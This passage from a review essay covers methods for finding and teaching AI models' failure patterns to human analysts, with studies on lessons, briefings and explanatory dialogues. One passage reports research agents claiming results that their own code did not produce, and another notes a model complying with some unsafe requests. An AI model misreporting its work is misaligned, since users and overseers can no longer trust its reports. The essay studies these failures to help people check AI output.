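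Direct prompting is by far the simplest method, and it often scored close to 4. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even when it received the model's written reasoning. That reasoning did not reliably help any method, and it sometimes led to descriptions of how many steps a problem needed instead of what the problem was about.

Stringham and colleagues checked the scores by hand and concluded that a description scoring 4 usually gives enough detail to teach, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead. For abstract algebra, direct prompting produced a description that scored 4. It mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups, so someone who knows the subject could recognise such a question. IntegrAI's description scored 3 because it referred only to complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which could describe almost any hard question.

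The comparison is a little unfair to IntegrAI because Stringham and colleagues had to switch off its main feature, which estimates people's prior reliance. They wanted patterns of model error, so they replaced that estimate with a fixed assumption. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, since at least three of the methods were given the number of patterns to find. It measured only whether a method found the known patterns. A method that also produced false ones would not have scored lower, although an analyst who learned them would reject good output.

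### Patterns that aren't real

False patterns are likely because a computer can try hundreds of groups, and some will have high error rates by luck. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a check that would work for the incident reports. The computer would attach the label "machine-translated" to 90 reports at random, calculate the difference in error rate between these and the rest, and repeat this many times with every candidate label. A real pattern should show a bigger difference than nearly all the random ones, and it should show up again in a batch of reports that nobody used in the search.

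They tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test designed to include a known weakness, the model got 65% of questions wrong when they required a chain of three table lookups and 7.5% wrong when they required only one. The check confirmed this pattern. On two public benchmarks, none of the 48 candidate patterns passed the check.

The model may still have had weak spots there. With 115 to 150 questions in each benchmark, the check would have confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the check to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. The translated reports would have a good chance of passing, since the model gets 67% of them wrong and 15% of the others, but many useful patterns are weaker than that. A builder could instead use a standard statistical correction for testing many patterns, which confirmed the same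 ones and raised fewer false alarms in simulations.

Some researchers group errors by their cause instead of by the kind of input. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had an LLM examine a sample of about 7,000 errors from 83 models, name the first major mistake in each, and sort the results into 17 categories, such as "computation error" and "missing required element". These categories are useful to a developer, who can try to fix the cause, but less useful to an analyst, who can't tell from the report or the answer that the model is about to make, or has just made, a logical error.

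The causes of mistakes are also hard to identify. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) used an LLM to classify the mistakes of twelve models on maths problems in eleven languages. One category covered cases where the model mentioned a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. Half of the mistakes fitted more than one category, so the share in this one ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order in which the classifier tried the categories.

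Native speakers of the languages almost always agreed with the LLM about whether an answer was wrong, but their agreement about whether the mistake belonged in this category was barely above chance. Much of the disagreement arose because the LLM and the speakers had different instructions. When Beesetty gave the LLM the speakers' instructions, its agreement with a second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), nearly as high as the agreement between the two groups.

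Beesetty also found that a clause was missing from the Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems, so the official answers no longer fitted the questions. The LLM had classified the resulting "errors" as reasoning failures. The invented pattern in machine-translated reports could have the same explanation. If the translation software dropped the sentence that identified the attack, the translation is at fault, and an analyst reading it would do no better than the model. So somebody has to read a sample of the errors before they go into a lesson.

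### Failures missing from the test

The models in Stringham and colleagues' study were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three versions of Claude 3. Their failure patterns are out of date, and nobody should teach them to people who use current models. But the study's lessons about method are still useful, as is its warning that no method can find a failure that the test cases don't contain.

Rare failures have nearly the same problem. If one incident report in 200 concerns industrial control equipment, a test of 1,000 reports will contain about five. Even if the model gets all five wrong, the coverage is only 0.025, and a builder who selects patterns by coverage will probably drop this pattern. Yet a missed attack on a power station could do more harm than all the other errors combined. Neither coverage nor error ratio includes how much harm a mistake does, so a builder would need to add that.

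One remedy is to write new test cases. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) starts from an existing benchmark and has an LLM generate more questions, using web search and code to verify the answers. The search alternates between new topics and small variations on questions the model got wrong. To describe a pattern of failures, ProbeLLM compares those at its edge with similar questions the model got right, which helps show where the weakness stops. It found eleven clusters of errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with two from the existing benchmarks, and ten for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with four. Each question cost less than ten cents.

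These questions can't be used to calculate coverage, however. The search deliberately targets cases where the model fails, so the share of errors in a cluster is a poor guide to how often an analyst would meet them. A builder would still have to count how often the pattern occurs in a sample of the analyst's own cases, which takes human labour, though perhaps not a huge amount. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) identified some groups of errors in toxic comment detection fairly accurately with 2–10% of the labels, by choosing carefully which comments to ask a person about.

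### Too many small patterns

Further searching can produce more patterns than anyone could learn. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They tested 22 combinations of model and software, using models such as GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, and collected 1,244 failures. These yielded 536 descriptions, or one for every two or three failures.

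Many of the descriptions are clear enough to teach. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions that didn't apply. One description is that Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max sometimes kept researching until time ran out and never created the required file. But that description is based on four failures, and a list of hundreds like it wouldn't work as a course.

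ProbeAgent offers a good way to shorten the list. After a failure, it builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else, such as the subject or the file format. If there are at least three new tasks and the agent makes the same mistake in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent classes the mistake as a habit. If the mistake never returns, it was probably specific to the original task. A builder could do the same with incident reports by machine-translating some English ones and checking whether the model starts to get them wrong. This would also help separate the effect of translation from that of whatever else the translated reports have in common.

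Some errors will not fit any pattern. In ProbeLLM's tests, the clustering step treated between 32% and 51% of the failures as noise, depending on the model. A course on failure patterns can't prepare an analyst for these, and she shouldn't finish it believing the model is safe wherever no pattern applies.

### When the model changes

A lesson can also become wrong when the model changes. On the same school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns above the threshold and GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. If an organisation had taught its staff to distrust the model on the five patterns and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four of the lessons would have been wrong, because the new model was usually right.

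Models of the same generation also fail in different ways. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes three models' failures on the same set of tasks. GPT-5.5 tended to get exact details wrong, such as the identifier of a software change, or to schedule meetings when people were unavailable. Claude Opus 4.7 produced more polished documents but missed security boundaries and the exact sources of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble with required formats and complied with some unsafe requests. A user who switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude would need to spend less time checking for scheduling conflicts and more time checking what its documents disclosed.

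Other evidence suggests that some lessons last longer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 800 attempts at scientific research by eight combinations of model and software, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Experts read the logs, code and data as well as the final reports, and found 45 failure patterns, such as claiming a result that the agent's own code did not produce. The same patterns recurred across all eight.

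The two findings are compatible, because a broad weakness can persist while the cases that trigger it change. "Check that the code produced the number in the report" is probably good advice for users of any of these agents, but an analyst can't use it to predict how often the next model will fail in this way, or on which reports. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also found that as the GPT and Mistral models improved, their errors fell into fewer, tighter clusters, some in specialist topics such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. These patterns are harder to find with a general test, and only people who know the subject can recognise them.

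A builder therefore has to keep the test cases and run them again whenever the model changes. The old patterns are a sensible place to start, but the builder needs to recalculate each one's error ratio before keeping it in the course. The builder also has to tell analysts who have already taken the course which warnings no longer apply, or they will go on rejecting answers that are now right.

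## Teaching failures with examples, rules and warnings

The simplest way to teach a list of failure patterns is to give every learner the same lesson, without taking questions. Such lessons are easy to build, so a tutor that holds a dialogue would have to teach people noticeably more to justify the extra work. Researchers have tested lessons made of examples, written rules and briefings about a model's limitations. Several of these lessons helped, though usually by less than the headline results suggest, and some learners became worse at judging the model.

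### Examples with feedback

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used an algorithm to choose examples meant to teach people when to hand a question over to an AI. In an earlier study, seven hand-picked examples had made people better at spotting the failures of a model that answers questions about pictures. Mozannar and colleagues assumed that people judge a model from memory. If a new case resembles an example they were taught, they do what was right in that example, and otherwise they do what they did before the lesson. The algorithm therefore picks examples where the right choice is also right for many similar cases.

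The participants answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers had removed a sentence from each passage to make the questions harder. For each question, participants could write an answer or press a button to let the AI answer. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

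The lesson had nine examples, each on a different topic, and every example had four steps:

1. The learner answered a question or let the AI answer it.
2. She saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. She saw two more questions, one where the same advice applied and one where the opposite advice applied, with ten words typical of the group.
4. She wrote a rule in her own words, such as "AI is bad at soccer", which stayed on her screen during the test.

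Fifty crowd workers took this lesson and then answered 15 new questions without feedback. Another 50 had no lesson but, unlike the taught group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and the untaught group scored 57.6. The lesson seems to have made up for not seeing the AI's answers. This comparison doesn't measure how much the lesson would help people who can see those answers, as analysts normally would.

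Only 25 of the 50 learners wrote correct rules. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians), too narrow, or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The learners with correct rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of that gap is probably due to differences between the learners themselves, since a careful reader is likely to do well at both tasks.

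Even a correct rule was hard to use. On the questions that these 25 learners handed over, the AI scored 53.4, barely above its 46.7 on the whole test. Anyone who followed a set of correct rules would rarely have handed over a question that the AI got wrong. The learners scored 73.9 on the questions they answered themselves, perhaps because they kept the ones they found easy. If so, they were relying more on their sense of their own ability than on what they had written about the AI.

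The algorithm might have chosen better examples with more information about the crowd workers, since it had no data on where they tended to go wrong. In simulations with artificial learners, accuracy was 16.7 points short of the ideal with no lesson. After lessons of 30 examples, the shortfall was 13.5 points when the algorithm lacked such data on the learner and 6.4 points when it had full information.

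### Rules with practice

Mozannar and colleagues supplied the rules in their later system, IntegrAI, instead of asking learners to write them. The course starts with a few practice cases and a card about the AI. The card lists the AI's inputs and outputs, the data it learned from, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and where the AI does unusually well or badly. It draws on a 2019 study in which Carrie Cai and colleagues learned from 21 pathologists what clinicians want to know about an AI before working with it. Their findings are a sensible guide to what a briefing should contain, but they don't show that a briefing improves decisions.

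The learner then takes a short lesson on each group of cases. In each lesson, she judges a case with the AI's output in view and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then reads a rule to use or ignore the AI on the whole group, such as "Ignore AI when it's a highway during the night", and can browse a gallery of similar cases. She also sees how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

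Mozannar and colleagues tested ten such lessons on the blurred traffic-light photographs, with 50 people in each group. They also tested seven on exam questions that GPT-3.5 answered. Everyone saw the card, including people who took no lessons, so the comparison measures what the lessons add to a briefing. Some participants also saw the relevant rule on screen during the test.

| Who decided, and with what help | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on exam questions |
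|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback but no rules | 80.4% | not tested |
| People with AI and on-screen rules, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and on-screen rules, after the lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the photographs, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without lessons, and the gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). The taught group also did better than people or the AI alone, and decided faster than the untaught group.

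It is less clear that the rules caused the gain. People who only practised and received feedback, on cases chosen by a different method, reached 80.4%. Given the published margins, the 2.2-point difference between them and the fully taught group could easily be chance. The rules were also hard to apply. Seven of the ten listed traffic lights among the picture's contents, but traffic lights were what participants were trying to detect. Another rule, which covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", would fit most photographs taken from a car.

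The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. People got only about half of these right on their own, so overriding GPT-3.5 helped only in subjects where it did even worse. The rules were again part of the problem. In one screenshot, the AI correctly answers "tooth gap" to a question about which trait a child is likely to inherit from his father, but the on-screen rule is to ignore it, on the grounds that the AI often fails on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". Participants who saw such rules without taking the lessons scored 5.2 points lower than those who saw none, though after correction this drop could be chance (p = 0.10).

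### Can learners foresee the errors?

A lesson can work without raising accuracy, so Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam-question lessons with the same rules but tested whether they changed when people would use the AI. Twenty people recorded, for each of 20 exam questions, whether they would use the AI, would avoid it or were unsure. They then took the lessons and repeated the task with the same questions.

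Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting whether the model would fail. The average gain was large (d = 0.88 standard deviations) and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). This is the best evidence that a fixed lesson can teach people where a language model fails.

The evidence is still fairly weak, because the study had no control group and people may do better on a question simply by seeing it a second time. This is a real worry because accuracy rose from 0% to 63% even on questions that matched none of the taught rules. The learners may have treated the lack of a matching rule as a clue, but a second look or greater familiarity with the task could have had the same effect.

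The participants were also unusually cooperative. They were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers recruited them after a pilot with six crowd workers, in which they trusted the responses of only two. Other studies of these lessons used crowd workers, so some of the weak results may come from people who weren't paying attention.

Even these learners often misapplied the rules. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, which one of the rules described well, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think that learners matched these questions to rules that didn't clearly apply. This seems plausible for the statistics questions, where accuracy fell from 50% to 31%, because a statistics question could fit the rule about "mathematical and quantitative questions", the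 rule about global statistics, or the catch-all rule from the tooth-gap example. Learners need practice in deciding which rule a new case falls under, and one practice case per rule gives them very little.

### Briefings about limitations

A briefing demands even less of the learner, who only has to read it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) compared five briefings on an AI that judges whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, using a sample of 418 people from the UK public. Everyone learned how the system worked and how accurate it was overall. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw two confident ones, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

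The participants then went through 15 cases. For each, they saw the image, the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heatmap of what influenced it. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

Only the warning about altered images improved calibration compared with the briefing without examples. Whether people had seen confident or unconfident predictions made no difference. Ventura and colleagues compared people's judgments with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases they had seen. After adjustment for differences between participants, the warning had a significant effect for three of the six measures when people rated their trust and for four when they estimated accuracy. It had no significant effect on a general trust questionnaire. Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent.

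The ratings also don't show whether anyone knew which predictions to doubt, because the researchers averaged each person's ratings over the 15 cases before comparing them with the AI's performance. The study didn't measure reliance either, since nobody had to act on a prediction.

The set of 15 cases that people saw explained about a third of the differences in calibration on the case ratings, while the briefing explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how well the AI did on their set. However, much of this effect could come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone answers 70% whatever they see, people have no error if the AI was 70% accurate on their set and are 20 points off if it was 50% accurate. The set then explains all the differences in calibration, even though nobody noticed how well the AI did. The set explained less than 7% of the differences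 in the raw ratings.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because the participants never found out which predictions were right. They had read a short guide to the signs of skin cancer, but few could have used it to catch the AI's mistakes.

A briefing's effect may also wear off. Mozannar and colleagues cite research by Yin and others which found that telling people a model's accuracy affected their trust in it, but that this effect shrank quickly once they saw the model at work.

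### Learning the task with the AI's help

Practice with an AI did help people who were learning the task itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. After a one-hour lecture, the trainees watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Half saw the cases with an AI's annotations, which outlined the nodule, described seven of its features and gave a probability that it was malignant. Everyone then diagnosed 30 new scans, half of each group with the AI's help. The AI was right on 25 of the 30.

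| Workshop | Accuracy without AI on the new scans | Accuracy with AI on the new scans |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI annotations | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| With AI annotations | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The annotated workshop reduced trainees' under-reliance on the AI's advice but not their over-reliance. When they had the AI's help on the new scans, they rejected its correct advice 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for trainees from the ordinary workshop. The two groups rejected its wrong advice about equally often, at 65.5% and 66.7% respectively.

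The paper also reports an analysis in which the annotated workshop did help trainees reject wrong advice. This analysis counts the AI as predicting cancer only when it gives a probability of at least 95%. By this standard, trainees from the annotated workshop rejected wrong advice 81.2% of the time, and the others did so 70.5% of the time. However, the published statistics imply that the stricter standard raises the number of AI mistakes from five to 13 of the 30 scans. The added mistakes are cancers that the AI had rated between 50% and 95% likely. A trainee who saw "80%" and diagnosed cancer would count as overriding the AI, although most people would say she had agreed with it.

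In a second experiment, with 240 trainees, one group had the AI's help on the first 15 scans but not on the next 15. They got 87.7% of those later scans right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had help. While they had the AI's help, they rejected 75.6% of its wrong advice and 13.8% of its right advice. They told right advice from wrong well, but no other group in this experiment saw the AI's advice during the test, so these figures can't show that practice improved this ability.

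Unlike the skin-lesion participants, the trainees could compare the AI's reading with their own, because they had attended a lecture and had the scan in front of them. Nobody taught them where this AI fails, so their better judgment of its advice probably came from knowing more about lung nodules. If so, an analyst new to both the job and the model may gain more from practice at the job than from a list of the model's weaknesses.

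Training everyone on the same annotated cases may also lead them to make the same mistakes, which would make a team's majority vote less reliable. He and colleagues calculated how well three trainees would do by majority vote. Without the AI's help on the new scans, those from the annotated workshop would reach 73.3%, compared with 79.7% if their mistakes had been independent. This 6.4-point shortfall was slightly larger than the 5.1 points for trainees who had never seen the AI. A course on a model's failures might have a similar effect, which would matter to analysts who check one another's work.

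### When warnings cause under-reliance

Showing people that an AI makes mistakes can also make them less willing to follow its good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this with 249 people and a set of logic questions. In one question, a physician notes that doctors in his country prescribe less ulcer medicine and concludes that people there have fewer ulcers. The participant has to choose the statement that most strengthens the argument. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. They did this for six questions, then four, then six more. After each set of six, they estimated how many they had got right.

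In half of the conditions, the middle four questions were a tutorial. It showed participants the correct answer next to their own and the AI's. When a participant was wrong, it also explained why the correct answer was right and theirs wasn't. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand. They hoped that people who overrated themselves would see their mistakes and rely on the AI more.

People who overrated themselves relied on the AI less than others did. The tutorial made their estimates of their own performance more accurate. Their reliance also became more appropriate, but the improvement was limited and not statistically significant. People who underrated themselves had started with better reliance and better scores. After the tutorial, their estimates also improved, but their reliance and accuracy got significantly worse. He et al. suggest that these people learned they were better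 than they had thought and concluded that they were better than the AI.

Part of this could be luck. With only six questions, someone who scores higher than she expected has often been lucky, and will tend to score lower next time even without a tutorial. The reverse holds for someone who scores lower than she expected.

The tutorial also made the AI look worse than it was. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but on only two of every six in the rest of the study, so someone could wrongly conclude from the tutorial that it fails half the time. Any course on failures runs this risk, because its examples are mostly failures. The remedy is to state the model's real error rate and include cases where the model is right and the learner is likely to be wrong. IntegrAI's lessons did both, and in the traffic-light study people pressed the button to use the AI's answer 25.5% of the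 time after the lessons, compared with 16.5% without them.

Excess caution does more damage when the model is more accurate outside its weak area. In the invented incident reports, an analyst who stopped using the model on machine-translated reports gained 40 correct answers. The model is right on 770 of the other 910 reports, or 85%. If she gets 75% of those right on her own, she loses about one correct answer for every ten she needlessly takes over, so she would have to take over about 400 to lose the whole gain. If the model were right on 95% of the other reports, she would lose it after 200. Warnings about a better model therefore have to be more precise, because each needless takeover loses more correct answers on average.

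### General AI training and training on one model

A course can teach the task, AI in general, or one particular model. A course on one model takes the most work because someone has to rewrite it whenever the model changes. General training would avoid that work if it were enough.

The tutorial study cites work by Chiang and others in which a brief session on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data reduced people's over-reliance on the model when the data was unlike its training data. But an analyst who has taken such a session still has to work out which of her cases are unfamiliar to the model, and the machine-translated reports may look ordinary to her even though they are unfamiliar to the model.

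In the skin-lesion study, people's scores on a test of general AI knowledge also did not reliably predict their trust or calibration. The test had only five questions and low reliability, so it could have missed a real effect.

Stringham and colleagues provide the clearest hint that specific lessons add something. People with graduate training in computer science improved by 11 percentage points at predicting GPT-3.5's failures, and the others improved by 20. The study was small and had no control group, but it suggests that even people who knew a lot about computing had something to learn about where this model went wrong.

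## How a dialogue turns an analyst's questions into explanations

In an explanatory dialogue, an analyst puzzled by a report can ask about the model's behaviour, such as why it classified the report as phishing or whether it often gets such reports wrong, and then follow up on the answers. A fixed lesson covers only the questions its author expected, so it will leave some of hers unanswered.

### One question from start to finish

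TalkToModel is a good example of such a dialogue because it keeps the steps separate. Slack, Krishna and colleagues built it to answer questions about models that predict things, such as whether a patient has diabetes, from a table of data (*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, 2022). Each column of the table, such as age or glucose level, is a feature.

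Suppose a nurse asks for the three most important features for people over 35.

1. A language model translates her question into a command, "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". It can only produce commands that the system is able to run.
2. The command calls for feature importance, which the system can calculate in several ways. It slightly alters the features that each method ranks highest, and picks the method whose top features change the prediction most.
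3. The system runs that method on the diabetes model for the patients over 35.
4. It puts the result into a sentence written in advance.
5. If the nurse then asks what would happen if "they" were ten years older, the system looks up the last group she asked about.

The language model only interprets the question. The numbers come from running the diabetes model and the wording comes from templates, so the language model cannot make up a result.

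### Which method answers which question

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matches common questions about a model to the explanation methods that can answer them. The table does the same for the invented incident-report model and adds a row for tested performance.

| The analyst's question | Method | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Why this label? | Feature importance | Estimates how much each word pushed the model towards or away from the label |
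| What would change it? | Counterfactual | Searches for the smallest change to the report that produces a different label |
| What if the report didn't mention passwords? | New run | Makes that change and runs the model again |
| How does the model behave in general? | Global summary | Calculates the usual effect of a word across many reports |
| How often is it wrong here? | Record of tested performance | Looks up the model's results on similar reports with known answers |

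Only the record of tested performance uses correct answers. The other methods need just the model and some reports, and they work the same way whether the model's label is right or wrong. For example, the model might label two reports as phishing because both contain the word "password", but be right about only one. Feature importance would give the same explanation for both.

An analyst who knows the subject can sometimes supply the correct answer herself, and she may notice that the model ignored the one sentence that matters. But this way she finds the model's mistakes one at a time and still doesn't know how common they are.

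TalkToModel can also search for patterns in a model's errors. When a user asks which patients the model usually gets wrong, the system fits a small decision tree to the errors and reports its rules. In an example about patients over 30, the model was wrong on 62.3% of the 53 patients who fitted one rule and on 100% of the two who fitted another. The answer included these patient counts, but a busy nurse may remember only the 100%, which could be due to chance with so few patients. A system that reports such patterns in conversation needs the same checks against chance as one that teaches them in a lesson.

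### A dialogue about translated reports

In this invented dialogue, an analyst reads a report that the model has labelled as phishing, but she thinks it describes an attack through a tampered software update.

The analyst asks the tutor why the model chose phishing. "The words 'message', 'link' and 'password' counted most," it answers. That sounds sensible, so she asks what would have changed the label. "If 'message' were 'update', the label would be 'supply-chain attack'," the tutor says. She asks what would happen without the sentence about passwords. The tutor runs the model again without it, and the label is still phishing. When she asks what the model usually looks for in phishing reports, the tutor lists the same three words.

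She now knows quite a lot about the model but not whether to believe it.

An analyst asks the tutor how often the model is wrong, and the tutor replies that it got 200 of 1,000 test reports wrong. She then asks about reports like the one she is reading. The tutor asks what she means by that and offers to compare reports by length, by office or by whether they are machine translations. She finds a note from translation software further down the report and chooses translations. The tutor tells her that the model got 60 of the 90 translated reports wrong, and 140 of the other 910.

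She isn't convinced. "Maybe our foreign offices just get harder cases." The tutor can't settle this from the record, so it takes 40 English reports that the model labelled correctly, has the software translate them into Portuguese and back, and runs the model on the results. It now gets 22 of them wrong. "So translation causes at least some of the errors," the tutor says. "Check the label yourself when a report is a translation. The model is right on about 85% of the others." (Translating a report twice probably does more damage than translating it once, so the 22 is likely to be an overestimate.)

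The counterfactual contained a clue that explains the mistake. The software had translated the Portuguese word for "update" as "message". But only the test record could show that the model often fails on translations.

The analyst could discover this only because somebody had recorded which test reports were translations and because she thought to ask about similar reports. If the first answer had satisfied her, she would have accepted a wrong label with more confidence than before.

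### Questioning simulated soldiers

An early tool for military trainees had the same weakness. After a live exercise, soldiers hold a review in which those who played the enemy explain what they did and why. Simulated soldiers can't normally do this, so researchers at the University of Southern California built a tool for questioning them. The trainee chose a moment in the exercise, a soldier and a question from a menu. The tool looked up the answer in the simulation's logs and put it into a template.

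*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, includes a sample dialogue in which a trainee asks an enemy soldier called Gligoric about his health and learns that he was unhurt at 2:26 but dead at 4:16. The trainee then goes back to 2:32 and asks Private Evans, on the other side, what he is shooting at. Lane and colleagues concede that trainees have to ask the right soldiers the right questions and understand the replies. They add that there is little evidence that people learn well from unguided discovery, which is why they were designing a tutor.

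Even a trainee who knew what to ask could not ask why a soldier did something. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, by Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, gives the example of a soldier who throws a grenade into a room before his team enters. He does this to suppress enemy fire, but the simulation stored only the sequence of steps and not their purpose, so a better interface could not have fixed the problem.

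*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) describes a training simulation with a virtual doctor. The trainee plays an army captain who has to persuade the doctor to move his clinic. In the sample exercise, the captain reveals a planned attack and the doctor ends the conversation. The simulation includes rules for how the doctor gains or loses trust in the captain, so the doctor can answer some "why" questions afterwards.

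The designers wrote 110 questions for the menu and kept some hidden until the trainee had asked a related one. For example, the trainee could ask why the negotiation failed only after asking about the doctor's negotiating position. A tutor also compared the trainee's questions with those in an ideal investigation and gave a hint if he missed one. In the sample dialogue, it tells him to ask question 6, which is still hidden because he hasn't asked question 5. The tutor had no information about how the questions depended on each other, a gap the designers planned to fix.

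Core and colleagues planned to evaluate the system but reported no results. Even so, the idea of an ideal investigation would suit a course on a model's failures. The ideal investigation would include the question about translated reports, and the tutor would steer the analyst towards it if she seemed ready to move on without asking it. A more advanced tutor would base its hints on an estimate of what she already knew.

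### When the analyst disagrees

The analyst's remark about harder cases was an objection rather than a question, and a tutor needs a way to handle it. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) derives rules for this from 398 explanation dialogues, taken from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and Supreme Court transcripts.

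In their protocol, a dialogue can start with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer can answer a question or ask what it means, as the tutor did with "reports like this one". After an explanation, the listener can accept it, ask for more or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the other side can concede or reply with a counterargument. The two sides can then return to the explanation or stop.

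Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people who played a computer version of *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. An AI tracked the opponent's eyes to predict where he would build next. A hidden person put the predictions into words, but the players thought they were talking to the AI. In one exchange, the AI predicted that the opponent would build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the AI agreed because he was now looking there.

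Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The other five broke it because people did two things at once, such as asking a question and starting an argument before they got an answer.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because the hidden person also followed the protocol and was told to end any dialogue that departed from it. The study didn't measure whether the players understood the predictions or used them well. The rules for arguments came mainly from conversations between people, since people rarely argued with the chatbots in the original 398 dialogues.

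The protocol is also incomplete for teaching. Under it, an explanation counts as understood when the listener acknowledges it, but an analyst may say "OK" just to get back to work. An earlier model by Douglas Walton, who studied argument, includes an examination in which the explainer checks whether the listener has understood. A tutor needs something like this, as well as a rule for when to concede, which the protocol lacks. A tutor that accepted every objection would have agreed that the foreign offices simply got harder cases.

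### When the system misreads the question

In tests on three datasets, TalkToModel's best language model produced exactly the right command for 63.5% to 76.8% of questions. It did so for only 24.1% to 51.2% of questions that combined operations in ways that weren't in its training data. A wrong command can still run, and the user then gets a clear and accurate answer to a different question from the one she asked.

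Current language models are better at this but still make mistakes. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant that explains a model for diagnosing heart disease. A general-purpose language model chooses from 20 functions, such as feature importance for one patient, and describes what it is about to do. The results go straight to the user's screen and never to the language model. This keeps patients' data private and prevents the language model from misreporting a result. But the language model also can't detect an odd result or interpret a question like "why is the second one so high?"

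The screen lists the functions the assistant used, so a careful user can notice when it has misread her question and rephrase the question. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 messages, and the models responded correctly to between 72.0% and 89.8% of them. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Type of message | Gemma 4 MoE | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 mini |
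|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 93.9% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| Relies on a detail from earlier in the conversation | 71.1% | 94.7% | 60.5% |
| Leaves out a necessary detail | 91.2% | 82.4% | 50.0% |
| Conflicts with the earlier conversation | 86.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Asks for something the assistant can't do | 92.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini remembered details well but did badly when it had to stop and ask, although there were only 15 messages of the conflicting type. When a user didn't specify a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes answered about patient 0 or patient 1 without saying they had assumed that patient. Some language models also answered questions about treatment by running explanations of the patient's diagnosis.

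The same thing could have happened with the translated reports. If the tutor had taken "reports like this one" to mean reports of similar length, it might have given the analyst a reassuring error rate. Instead, it asked her what she meant, which took a few seconds and led her to the model's weakness.

### Is talking better than a dashboard?

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard that offers similar analyses through charts and menus. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant used each tool to answer five questions about the diabetes model, and could choose "could not determine" as an answer.

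| Group | Measure | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers | Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group | Questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group | Correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

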